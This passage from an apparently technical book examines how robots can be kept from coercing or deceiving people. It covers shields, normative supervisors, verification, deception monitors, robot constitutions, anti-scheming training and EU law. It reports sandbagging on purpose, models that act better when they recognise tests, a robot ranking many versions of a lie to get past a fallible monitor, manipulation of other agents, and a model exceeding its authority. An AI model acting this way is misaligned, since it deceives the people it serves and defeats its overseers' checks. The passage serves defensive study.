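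The robot saved neither person in about 42 per cent of runs. Its rule gave it no reason to prefer one over the other, so it could waver until it was too late to save either. Small differences in timing and starting position sometimes broke the tie. A robot that picked one person at random and kept to that choice would probably have done better.

The method depends on accurate predictions. In these trials, cameras tracked every robot and the engine had a ready-made map, so it couldn't respond to changes in its surroundings. The rule also gives no weight to freedom. If the engine rated eating cake as a danger of 2 and finding the cupboard blocked as 0, the robot would block the cupboard. Winfield (2014), in *On internal models, part 2*, calls the robot "minimally ethical" and doesn't claim that an ethicist would accept it as ethical.

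### Limiting violations on average

Engineers can also give each action a cost as well as a reward, and set a limit on the expected cost. This is a constrained decision problem. The robot looks for the policy that makes

E[*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + …] as large as possible, subject to E[*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃ + …] ≤ *d*

where *c*₁ is the cost of the first step, *c*₂ the cost of the second, and so on, and *d* is the limit.

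In the earlier example of the man with diabetes, reminders keep him from eating cake on four evenings in ten, and lies do so on nine. Suppose he is in an ordinary mood on eight evenings in ten, when reminders work half the time, and has a craving on the other two, when reminders never work. Lies work equally well in either mood. The designers allow an average of one lie every ten evenings.

On an ordinary evening, a lie raises the chance of success by 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. On a craving evening, it raises it by 0.9. The robot therefore does best by saving all its lies for the cravings. These make up a fifth of evenings, so it can lie on half of them:

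Lies per evening: 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1

Chance of no cake: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.49

Engineers often solve such problems by applying a penalty to each lie and adjusting it until the average rate of lying meets the limit. With a penalty below 0.4, this robot would lie every evening. Between 0.4 and 0.9, it would lie on every craving evening, which is twice the limit. Above 0.9, it would never lie. At exactly 0.9, lying during a craving brings no net gain or loss, so the robot can lie on half of those evenings.

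The robot stays within its limit while telling the man about 37 lies a year, all on the evenings when he most wants his cake. If a company with 500 robots averaged the lies over all its customers, the robots could meet the same limit by lying to 50 customers every evening and never to the other 450.

Only a limit of zero on the average penalty fits the two-part design. Because no penalty here is negative, an average of zero means every lie has a probability of zero. Testing can't establish this. If engineers observe 300 evenings without a lie, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the robot lies on fewer than about 1 per cent of evenings. Among 500 robots, that could still mean five lies a night. A robot that learns by trial and error may also tell lies before it learns the penalty for them.

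### Shields that plan ahead

A shield prevents violations during learning as well as afterwards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a controller that learns to run a hot-water tank efficiently. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Water flows in at one to two litres per second when the valve is open, and flows out at up to one litre per second. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

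The designers write these rules in temporal logic, which can express when things must be true. For example,

G(level < 100)

means that the level must always be below 100 litres. A filter that waited until the tank was nearly full would act too late, because a newly opened valve can add six litres before it may close. The shield therefore refuses to open the valve when the level is above 93.

To find such limits, a computer treats the problem as a game that the controller plays against the environment. It works out every state from which the controller can still avoid breaking a rule, whatever the environment does. The shield then allows only actions that are certain to lead to one of those states. For the tank, the game has 602 states.

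The shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the learner choose and replace any unsafe choice. If it replaces choices, the designers can punish the learner for each unsafe proposal or give it the reward that the safe replacement earned. Either way, the learner may go on proposing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded learner never breaks the rules, provided that the shield's model of the environment includes everything that can happen. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if, according to the model, the action could lead to a violation that nobody could then prevent. The model can be much simpler than the real tank, but if the real valve let in more water than the model allows for, such as three litres per second, the tank could overflow despite the proof.

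### Rules with exceptions

Many rules that people live by have exceptions, and deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, can express them. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis on teaching norms to learning machines, gives the general pattern:

O(*p*) and P(not *p* | *q*)

Suppose one rule makes *p* obligatory, and another lifts that obligation when *q* is true. For a home robot, *p* might be keeping Ada's falls private, and *q* might be that she is unconscious. The two rules conflict whenever she is unconscious. A defeasible logic resolves the conflict by letting the exception override the general rule.

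The thesis separates regulative norms, which make things obligatory, permitted or forbidden, from constitutive norms, which determine what counts as what. For example, a constitutive norm might be that leaning on a door while someone pushes it counts as force. Constitutive norms are the hard part of formalizing rules about coercion and deception. "Do not threaten" is easy to write in logic, but somebody still has to list what counts as a threat.

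Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues used this kind of logic to build a "normative supervisor" for machines that have already learned a task. At each step, the supervisor translates the situation and the norms into logical statements, and a theorem prover works out what follows from them. The machine then takes the compliant action that its trained policy ranks highest. Because the norms are separate from that policy, engineers can change them easily. The supervisor also records events, which could later help explain why the robot refused to do something. Neufeld and colleagues also wanted it to handle situations where no action complies with every norm.

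The supervisor was tested on versions of the arcade game Pac-Man. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) then used it during training to decide when to penalize the learner. The learner treated avoiding violations as a separate objective from its ordinary task, and the method worked regardless of the size of the penalty.

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, extended the approach to obligations that begin when the machine has broken another rule. An honest robot needs such obligations because a ban on misleading Ada doesn't tell it to correct her mistake if it has already misled her. Their method trains the learner to keep its penalties for violations low, so a strict ban would still require a check on each action after training. In 2026, researchers were still testing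 methods of this kind on Pac-Man, which can't test rules about deception because the game has no one to deceive.

### Proving what the robot will choose

Engineers use formal verification to prove that a robot's decisions follow certain rules before anyone uses the robot. In one common method, model checking, a computer explores every path that the decision program could take and looks for one that breaks a rule. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) studied a program that has explicit beliefs, goals and plans and ranks its plans by an ethical policy. They proved that it always chooses the most ethical plan available, given its beliefs.

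The proof shows only that the robot chooses the best plan given its beliefs, which may be wrong. Suppose the robot locks the front door for the night because it believes Ada is asleep, when she is standing on the step outside. The proof still holds, because locking the door was the best plan given that belief. In slides for a talk on this work, Fisher says that such a proof covers what the system tries to do and why, but not what it actually does.

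Verification works on simulators too. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes a check of a model of Winfield's consequence engine. The check confirmed that the model chooses actions that keep people out of harm's way if it can. The language for writing the engine's rules ranks people first and then outcomes. The paper describes this ranking as too simple for homes, where a person's privacy often conflicts with the need to report something. Somebody must also supply the ranking, since the engine can't work out ethical priorities for itself.

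Deciding what to prove is also hard. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, point out that some ethical dilemmas have no agreed solution, and argue that asking the people affected about their values is not enough to guarantee a correct system. Bans on coercion and deception are more manageable because they don't require settling the rest of ethics first, but engineers still have to define coercion and deception in terms a program can check.

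### What the monitor must know about a person

A runtime monitor checks each action before the robot carries it out. It can detect most physical force with sensors, but whether an action threatens Ada or gives her a false belief depends on her options and on what she thinks.

To recognise a threat, the monitor needs to know what the robot will do if she refuses, what it would or should have done otherwise, and how much the difference matters to her. The robot's program and the care company's contract can supply much of the first two. Only the third requires a model of Ada, and designers can sometimes avoid it by protecting the services she is owed:

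G(shopping day → deliver groceries)

With this rule, the robot delivers her groceries on every shopping day, whether or not she has bathed. Because a shield plans ahead, it would also stop the robot from letting its battery run flat the night before. So the robot couldn't carry out a threat to withhold the groceries. If it made the threat anyway, the threat would be a false statement about its own future behaviour, which the monitor could check against the rule. But this wouldn't catch pressure from endless reminders, or threats about things nobody thought to list, such as telling her son about the baths.

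Without a model of Ada, a monitor can catch only some deception. If it had access to the phone log, it would block "Your son hasn't called" if he had. It would allow the misleading reply "The phone hasn't rung since lunch" because that is true. To catch this reply, the monitor needs to represent that Ada was asking about her son, doesn't know he rang in the morning, and will take the answer to mean he didn't ring.

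The models of people in these experiments are far simpler than that. Winfield and colleagues' engine predicted where a "person" would move, which they call a very simple artificial theory of mind, but it didn't represent what the person believed. Language models can guess much better what someone will take a sentence to mean, but a guess can't support the kind of proof a shield offers, and a shield that allowed for every possible misunderstanding would keep the robot silent.

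### False alarms and missed lies

Suppose engineers build a monitor for deception that is 95 per cent accurate, meaning that it flags 95 per cent of deceptive sentences and passes 95 per cent of honest ones. The robot says a hundred sentences a day to Ada, and one in a thousand is deceptive. Over a hundred days, the expected results are:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive sentences | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
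| Honest sentences | 499.5 | 9,490.5 | 9,990 |

Fewer than 2 per cent of the 509 alarms are correct, because honest sentences far outnumber dishonest ones. For half of the alarms to be correct, the monitor would have to flag only about one honest sentence in a thousand, instead of one in twenty.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what the robot does after an alarm. If it stopped talking until a person reviewed the sentence, Ada would face about five pointless interruptions a day and would probably want the monitor switched off. If it only had to restate the sentence more plainly, five false alarms a day would be tolerable. Urgent warnings need separate treatment because the monitor would also flag one in twenty honest warnings about a pan on fire.

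Requiring two monitors to agree would reduce false alarms. If their errors were independent, they would both flag only 0.25 per cent of honest sentences and still catch about 90 per cent of deceptive ones. About a quarter of the alarms would then be correct. But both monitors would probably rely on similar models of Ada, so they would tend to make the same mistakes.

The missed lies could be a bigger problem. In one home, the monitor misses a deceptive sentence about once every 200 days, but across 500 homes it misses two or three a day. These figures also assume that the robot doesn't search for sentences that pass. In one version of Alshiekh and colleagues' shield, the learner submits a ranked list of actions and the shield takes the first safe one. This works for the water tank, where the shield's judgement is reliable. With a fallible monitor, a robot could rank 20 versions of a lie at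 the top of its list. If the monitor had an independent 5 per cent chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one got through would be

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

A safer design would switch to a fixed, plain answer after the first alarm. Engineers should also be careful about penalizing the robot for alarms during training, because it might learn which lies the monitor misses instead of learning to be honest.

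### One changed line of code

A robot that can predict people well enough to protect them can also use those predictions against them. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018) demonstrated this with two NAO robots, one standing in for a person. The stand-in had to walk to one of two buttons without being told which was correct. The other robot had the answer and could do nothing, walk to either button, or point to either one. It predicted the stand-in's destination from its direction of movement, and assumed that the stand-in would go wherever it was pointed.

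About once a second, the robot predicted the result of each action and scored it with the formula

*q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*D* − 0.25)))

where *D* is the final distance in metres from the wrong button. Someone standing on the wrong button scores 0.08, and someone a metre away from it scores almost 1. The robot calculated one score for the person, *q*ₕ, and one for itself, *q*ᵣ. A single line of code determined which score it tried to maximise.

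| Version | Score it maximises | If she heads for the correct button | If she heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | *q*ₕ | does nothing | points to the correct one |
| Competitive | *q*ᵣ | goes to the correct button and blocks her | goes to the correct button itself |
| Aggressive | −*q*ₕ | points to the wrong one | does nothing |

Adding a minus sign was enough to turn the ethical version into the aggressive one. Both versions predicted that Ada would trust the robot's pointing, but the aggressive one used this prediction to deceive her rather than help her. A monitor for deception carries a similar risk, because if its model of Ada can recognise which sentences would mislead her, someone could use that model to find the most misleading ones.

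Separate constraints would limit the damage from a corrupted objective. With a working ban on deception, the aggressive robot couldn't point to the wrong button, though it could still stand by while the person walked to it. A ban on force might stop the competitive robot from blocking her way, but not from reaching the button first. This protection fails if whoever changes the objective can also change the constraints, so designers should keep the two apart and lock the constraints more securely.

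Vanderelst and Winfield worry about manufacturers who exploit their customers, owners or technicians who choose bad settings, and hackers who alter a whole fleet of driverless cars at once. They suggest removing adjustable ethics settings, encrypting the rules, and having the robot verify its rules with a secure server. If verification fails, they suggest that the robot operate without explicit ethics. That would be wrong for the two-part design, because the robot would keep pursuing its objective without its constraints. The robot should instead put down any object or person it is carrying and then stop.

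Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that these risks raise serious doubts about building ethical decision-making into real safety-critical robots. The experiment supports this only in part, because it shows how little someone with access to the code has to change, but not how easily an outsider could get that access. They accept that hackers can also attack robots without ethical rules, but argue that concentrating a robot's behaviour in a few rules makes the robot easier to turn into a weapon. This argument is more convincing for a car than for a care robot. A car can brake for people without knowing what they want, but a care robot has to predict what Ada wants and how she will respond just to be useful. Without ethical rules, it would still have most of that knowledge, which someone could misuse.

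## Limits written in ordinary language: robot constitutions, training and law

Engineers who build a formal shield must first define coercion and deception in terms a program can check. If a language model runs the robot, they can write the rule in English instead. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) recalls that in 2009 roboticists said they could not build Asimov's laws into robots because the laws were in English. Engineers can now write such laws as a robot constitution and put it at the top of the text a model reads before each request.

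The constitution can also be used to check each action. Suppose Ada's robot is about to block the kitchen door. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, receives the camera image, a description of the robot's job, the proposed action and the constitution. It checks whether the action violates the constitution, cites the rule and suggests an alternative. Sermanet and colleagues propose running this check in a separate "safety brain" between the model that talks to people and the robot's motors. They built the check, but not the secure system that would have to surround it.

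A rule written in ordinary language can cover cases that a formal rule misses. A language model given the rule "do not mislead Ada" might reject the true but misleading answer about her son's call, which a simple monitor would allow. But nobody can prove that it will, because the rule's effect depends on how the model interprets it.

### Rules from imagined accidents

Sermanet and colleagues generated most of their rules automatically. They started with ordinary pictures of homes and offices. For each picture, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, proposed a change that would make the scene dangerous, and an image generator made the change. In one case, it added a chainsaw to a table beside a fruit bowl. Gemini then invented jobs for a robot in each scene, wrote good, neutral and bad instructions for each job, and wrote rules that would exclude the bad instructions. One rule was "I shall never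 point a running chainsaw at any living being."

This produces thousands of rules, many of them nearly identical, so a program goes through them one at a time. It uses a language model to check whether each rule overlaps with the list so far or raises an ethical problem. The program typically accepts about 6 per cent of the rules.

In the last step, amendment, the model generates a situation in which following a rule would go wrong, rewrites the rule to deal with it, and repeats this up to ten times. Asimov's First Law, read literally, would stop a robot surgeon from cutting a patient open to save his life, so the amended law requires the robot to minimise harm.

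That is sensible for surgery, but it turns a constraint into one consideration to weigh against others. Under one amended constitution, the robot must put safety first "unless a greater good for humanity or for my own existence" justifies more risk. A ban on deception amended the same way would probably gain an exception for the woman who asks after her dead husband. After ten rounds of amendment, it might allow any lie that seemed to do more good than harm.

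Amending a rule can also tighten it. Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), in *SciFi-Benchmark*, describe a rule from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* that let robots use violence in immediate self-defence. After five amendments, the robot could not defend itself if doing so posed any risk to a human. Whether amendments tighten or loosen a rule depends on which problems the model happens to generate, so somebody has to read the result. Both papers insist on human review, but the best-scoring constitution in the first paper is about 298,000 characters long, the length of a short novel.

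### What the scores measure

To test the constitutions, Sermanet and colleagues built the ASIMOV Benchmark, a collection of situations and proposed actions. People judged whether each action in a sample was undesirable, and a model's score is how often it agrees with them. Random guessing scores about 50 per cent. In a second version, the researchers told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still obey its constitution strictly. The table gives results for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

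| Rules the model received | Normal | Good and bad swapped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules | 85.6% | 63.4% | 74.5% |
| The same 128 rules after ten amendments | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The paper's headline figure of 84.3 per cent is the average in the last row. In normal use, the best list in the table beat no list by only four points. The researchers acknowledge that even this comparison favours the constitutions. Models with rules were asked whether an action broke them, while models without rules were asked the vaguer question of whether the action was undesirable.

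Scores with good and bad swapped are more informative than scores in normal use, because they show how much a constitution relies on the model's own values. One short constitution tells the robot to do what a good person would do. An amended version of it scored 88.8 per cent in normal use but 61.3 per cent with good and bad swapped, since a model with reversed values misreads "good". A rule against leaving a fenced area needs no such interpretation. A constitution against coercion should therefore contain plenty of specific rules such as "deliver Ada's groceries whether or not she has bathed", because "respect Ada's autonomy" leaves more for the model to interpret.

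The same wording can also affect two models differently. On questions about injuries, Asimov's laws lowered Gemini's score from 89.7 to 87.6 per cent but raised the score of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, from 90.6 to 92.0. A list of six generated rules brought both above 93 per cent. A company that replaces the model in its robots should therefore test its constitution again, even if the wording has not changed.

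Another experiment tested whether a separate check could catch a car's dangerous driving commands. The researchers assumed that the car's main model had already produced one of seven such commands, and ran the check on each. Without a constitution, the check rejected five. Still without a constitution, it rejected all seven when the researchers had it reason through examples first and reminded it that the situation was real. However, because every command was dangerous, a check that rejected everything would also have had a perfect score. In a live demonstration, the system was too restrictive and blocked someone from cutting a banana because a rule protected fragile items.

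All these scores come from models answering written questions, some with still images. No robot carried out an action, so the results show whether a model can recognise a bad instruction but not whether a robot it controls would refuse one.

### How little the rules say about lies and pressure

The rules generated from pictures barely address the two prohibitions. Sermanet and colleagues print one list of 32 rules and another about twice as long, and neither mentions deception, coercion or autonomy. They cover spills, fires, sharp tools and recycling. The closest rules tell the robot to report its observations accurately, respect people's privacy and "obtain consent before performing any actions". The method explains this gap, because a picture can show a chainsaw more easily than the fact that Ada's son rang this morning.

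The injury questions have a similar limitation. Gemini wrote them from 338,265 American emergency-room cases. In one, a 68-year-old woman wants something from a high shelf, and the model has to judge the instruction to stand on the very edge of a chair. A correct answer identifies the danger, but the question doesn't test whether a robot would warn her, offer to get the item for her or hold her down.

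Science fiction was a much better source. For the *SciFi-Benchmark*, a language model recalled decisions that machines make in 824 works, including 95 non-fiction books about AI and robotics, and wrote alternatives to each decision. This produced 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers, and more than 13,000 rules. One rule forbids the robot to use its abilities "to deceive, manipulate, or control humans". Others, which Asimov's Machines would have broken, forbid forced participation and the manipulation of evidence "even with good intentions".

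These lists still put welfare first. A model ranked the rules by importance, and in the longest published list the first rule places people's safety and well-being above all other goals. The second forbids the robot to stand by when someone's well-being is at risk, much like the inaction clause in Asimov's First Law. The rule against deceiving people is number 32. A robot that treated this order as a ranking would lie about the mouldy cake. To fit the two-part design, people would have to move the prohibitions to the top and state that no other rule overrides them.

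The high scores on the *SciFi-Benchmark* rest on a small sample. Three people labelled 264 answers to 51 questions from six works, and the main results use only the 189 answers on which all three agreed. The fictional machines' decisions matched these labels 21.2 per cent of the time. Gemini without rules matched them 79.4 per cent of the time, and an amended version of Asimov's laws raised this to 95.8 per cent. With good and bad swapped, agreement under the amended laws fell to 45.0 per cent. The paper also reports 92.3 per cent with good and bad swapped, but that was for a different constitution of about 309,000 characters, and no single constitution achieved both high scores.

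Some of the questions involve lying, but they don't test it separately from other considerations. In one, HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, must decide whether to let an astronaut back into the ship. One option is to invent a malfunction as an excuse for keeping him out while secretly arranging a rescue. Another is to open the airlock and explain everything. A model with no rule against lying could still choose to open the airlock, just to save the astronaut's life. A proper test would offer a choice between a lie that helps the person, such as the one about the cake, and a truthful answer that helps less.

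### The robot models of 2025 and 2026

Later versions of the benchmark concentrate on physical danger. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents ASIMOV-2.0, which tests whether models understand injuries, notice danger in video and respect the limits of a particular robot body. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, every major model in that study broke at least 30 per cent of the limits when it had to consider the robot's body, physics and images together. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

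Google's own robots use several layers of protection. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) lists reasoning about safety before acting, respectful dialogue, and low-level collision avoidance. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) added the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark with its Gemini Robotics 2 models. According to Digital Trends' *Google’s new AI gives robots better balance, smarter hands, and teamwork capabilities*, it tests whether a robot refuses a risky action or asks a human for help when it should. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* claims significant gains in following safety instructions and responding to people nearby. The robots should stop when someone enters their working area, though Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". In November, Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) announced a successor with better dexterity,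 reliability and safety.

The safety measures Google highlights in these releases concern accidents and risky commands. A robot could do well on all of them and still falsely tell Ada that the bus had stopped running. Of these measures, asking a human when unsure is the most useful for the two-part design, provided the robot asks Ada when the decision is hers.

Independent researchers have begun to use general-purpose models to control real robot arms. *LEASH* (2026) describes 3,312 simulated runs and 143 physical ones with models such as GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, with and without an added safety system. The researchers left GPT-6 Luna out of the physical tests because it had moved the arm unpredictably in earlier trials. They were right to protect their operators, but the physical results therefore omit a model they considered too dangerous to test.

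### Training a model not to deceive

Robots increasingly get their honesty or dishonesty from the general language models they are built on. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), for example, describes a robot reasoning model based on Gemini 3.5 Flash. Developers can train such a model to follow a rule without rereading it each time.

Kolář (2026), in *Emergent Alignment*, tried this with a small text model. Other researchers had found that training a model to cheat at programming can also make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Kolář repeated that training but had the model review its own answers with a question based on Asimov's laws. It then learned to avoid the answers it had judged unethical. The quantity that training reduces is

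total loss = task loss + 0.1 × ethics loss

where each loss is a number that grows as the model does worse. A larger model scored the results, giving 91 out of 100 with the method and 85 without it. Replacing Asimov's laws with "what would Jesus do?" or the standard of a reasonable, law-abiding person made almost no difference. The model evidently relied on its existing sense of right and wrong, so a vague question was enough. The formula is also a penalty, like most training, so a good score doesn't establish that the model will never break the rule.

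*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) was a larger study aimed directly at deception. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for hidden misconduct, worked on it with OpenAI. The researchers looked for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. In one test, a model came across a document saying that models that did too well in chemistry would not be deployed, and it then got some chemistry questions wrong on purpose.

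The researchers wrote a short specification that forbids covert action and strategic deception and requires the model to openly report conflicts between its instructions. They collected examples of a model, given the specification, reasoning about its rules before answering. They then trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason this way without seeing the text, and rewarded them for complying. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate of covert action fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

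If each of 500 robots met one such temptation a day, even a rate of 0.4 per cent would mean about two covert actions daily. Such temptations may be rarer in practice, because the researchers designed the tests to provoke misconduct.

The more serious doubt is that the models often recognised the tests. After training, they mentioned more often in their reasoning that somebody might be evaluating them. When the researchers altered the reasoning to remove such remarks, covert actions became more common. Consider a hypothetical model that learned nothing from its training except to behave well whenever it noticed a test. If it noticed 97 per cent of tests, its measured rate would be

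13% × 0.03 = 0.4%

although its conduct everywhere else would be unchanged. The researchers don't claim that this is what happened, but they could not rule out that awareness of the tests explains part of the improvement.

Records of ordinary use avoid some of this problem. In its system card for GPT-5 (2025), a safety report published with the model, OpenAI estimated from real ChatGPT conversations that 4.8 per cent of o3's answers involved some deception, compared with 2.1 per cent for GPT-5 when it reasoned first. An automated monitor judged the answers, so the figures also depend on what it missed. The equivalent records for a household robot would describe people's private lives, and many owners would reasonably refuse to share them.

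The problem persists in newer models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes a test in which several AI agents interacted. When told to pursue a narrow goal single-mindedly, the model was more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive the other agents.

A developer can also decline to release a model that doesn't respect its limits. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authority. This fault is different from lying, but it matters for any written constraint, because a robot that exceeds its authority may also ignore its constitution. The decision was voluntary and depended on the company finding the fault before its customers did.

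The experiments on training and the decision about Astra all concern models that write text or operate software. They don't show whether the effects of honesty training last when developers adapt a model to control a robot. They also don't cover nonverbal deception, such as a robot turning its eyes away while it keeps recording.

### What European law forbids

Law also specifies limits in ordinary language, but courts, rather than a model, interpret it. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative and exploitative AI systems since 2 February 2025. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

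Suppose Elsa gets up to have lunch with her neighbour, and her companion robot says, "Please don't go. I'm so lonely without you." Companion apps already say things like this when users leave. The first ban in Article 5 has several elements and applies only when all of them are present.

| Element | The robot pleads once | It pleads every day for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system | yes | yes |
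| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | probably, since it plays on guilt and claims a feeling it lacks | probably |
| The aim or effect is to distort her behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision | arguable | more likely |
| She therefore makes a decision she would not otherwise have made | yes, if she stays | yes, if she keeps staying |
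| This causes significant harm, to her or someone else, or is reasonably likely to | no | perhaps, if she loses her friends or becomes depressed |

The ban covers the effect as well as the aim, so a manufacturer can't escape it just by saying that it meant no harm. In its February 2025 guidelines on Article 5, the European Commission accepts that a system may learn manipulative techniques without anyone planning it, either from its training data or because they get better feedback from people. The models that Williams and colleagues trained on users' ratings learned manipulation from feedback in this way. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the article means.

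Harm is the hardest element to establish. According to the guidelines, it can be physical, psychological or financial, and its significance depends partly on how severe and lasting it is and how vulnerable the person is. The Act's preamble adds that harm can build up over time, which helps Elsa's case if the robot pleads every day. The preamble also exempts lawful medical treatment, for example when a patient has given explicit consent, so a therapist could use a persuasive robot in ways that a toy company could not.

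A second ban covers systems that exploit someone's vulnerability due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. It applies even if the system uses no manipulative or deceptive technique, provided the system materially distorts behaviour and meets the same requirement of significant harm. Elsa could probably rely on her age, and a resident with dementia on her disability. Loneliness isn't on the list, so a lonely man of forty with the same robot might have only the first ban to protect him.

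Both provisions ban manipulation only when it does enough damage. That is reasonable for a law that carries heavy fines, because regulators can examine a year of evidence before they decide. A robot would have to predict the damage before each sentence, and its maker would have an interest in low estimates. A constitution should therefore leave out the damage requirement. The rule "Never claim a feeling in order to change what Elsa decides" is stricter than the Act and much easier to check.

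Neither ban mentions force or threats. Each country's criminal law covers the worst cases, and a 2005 EU directive on unfair commercial practices prohibits harassment, coercion and undue influence that lead consumers into transactions. If the robot pleaded with Elsa to renew her subscription, the directive might help her more than either ban, because it doesn't require proof of significant harm.

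Article 50 of the Act also requires providers to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people learn they are interacting with an AI, no later than their first interaction. This disclosure duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The amending law of July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change this date.

Providers need not tell people what would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, but according to the preamble, they should consider the age and disabilities of the people a system is meant for. Even if a robot for dementia care is a talking plastic seal, its maker probably can't assume that residents will see it is a machine or remember a notice. The rule also does little for Elsa, whose memory is good, because she has always known that her companion is a robot and may still believe that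 it is lonely.
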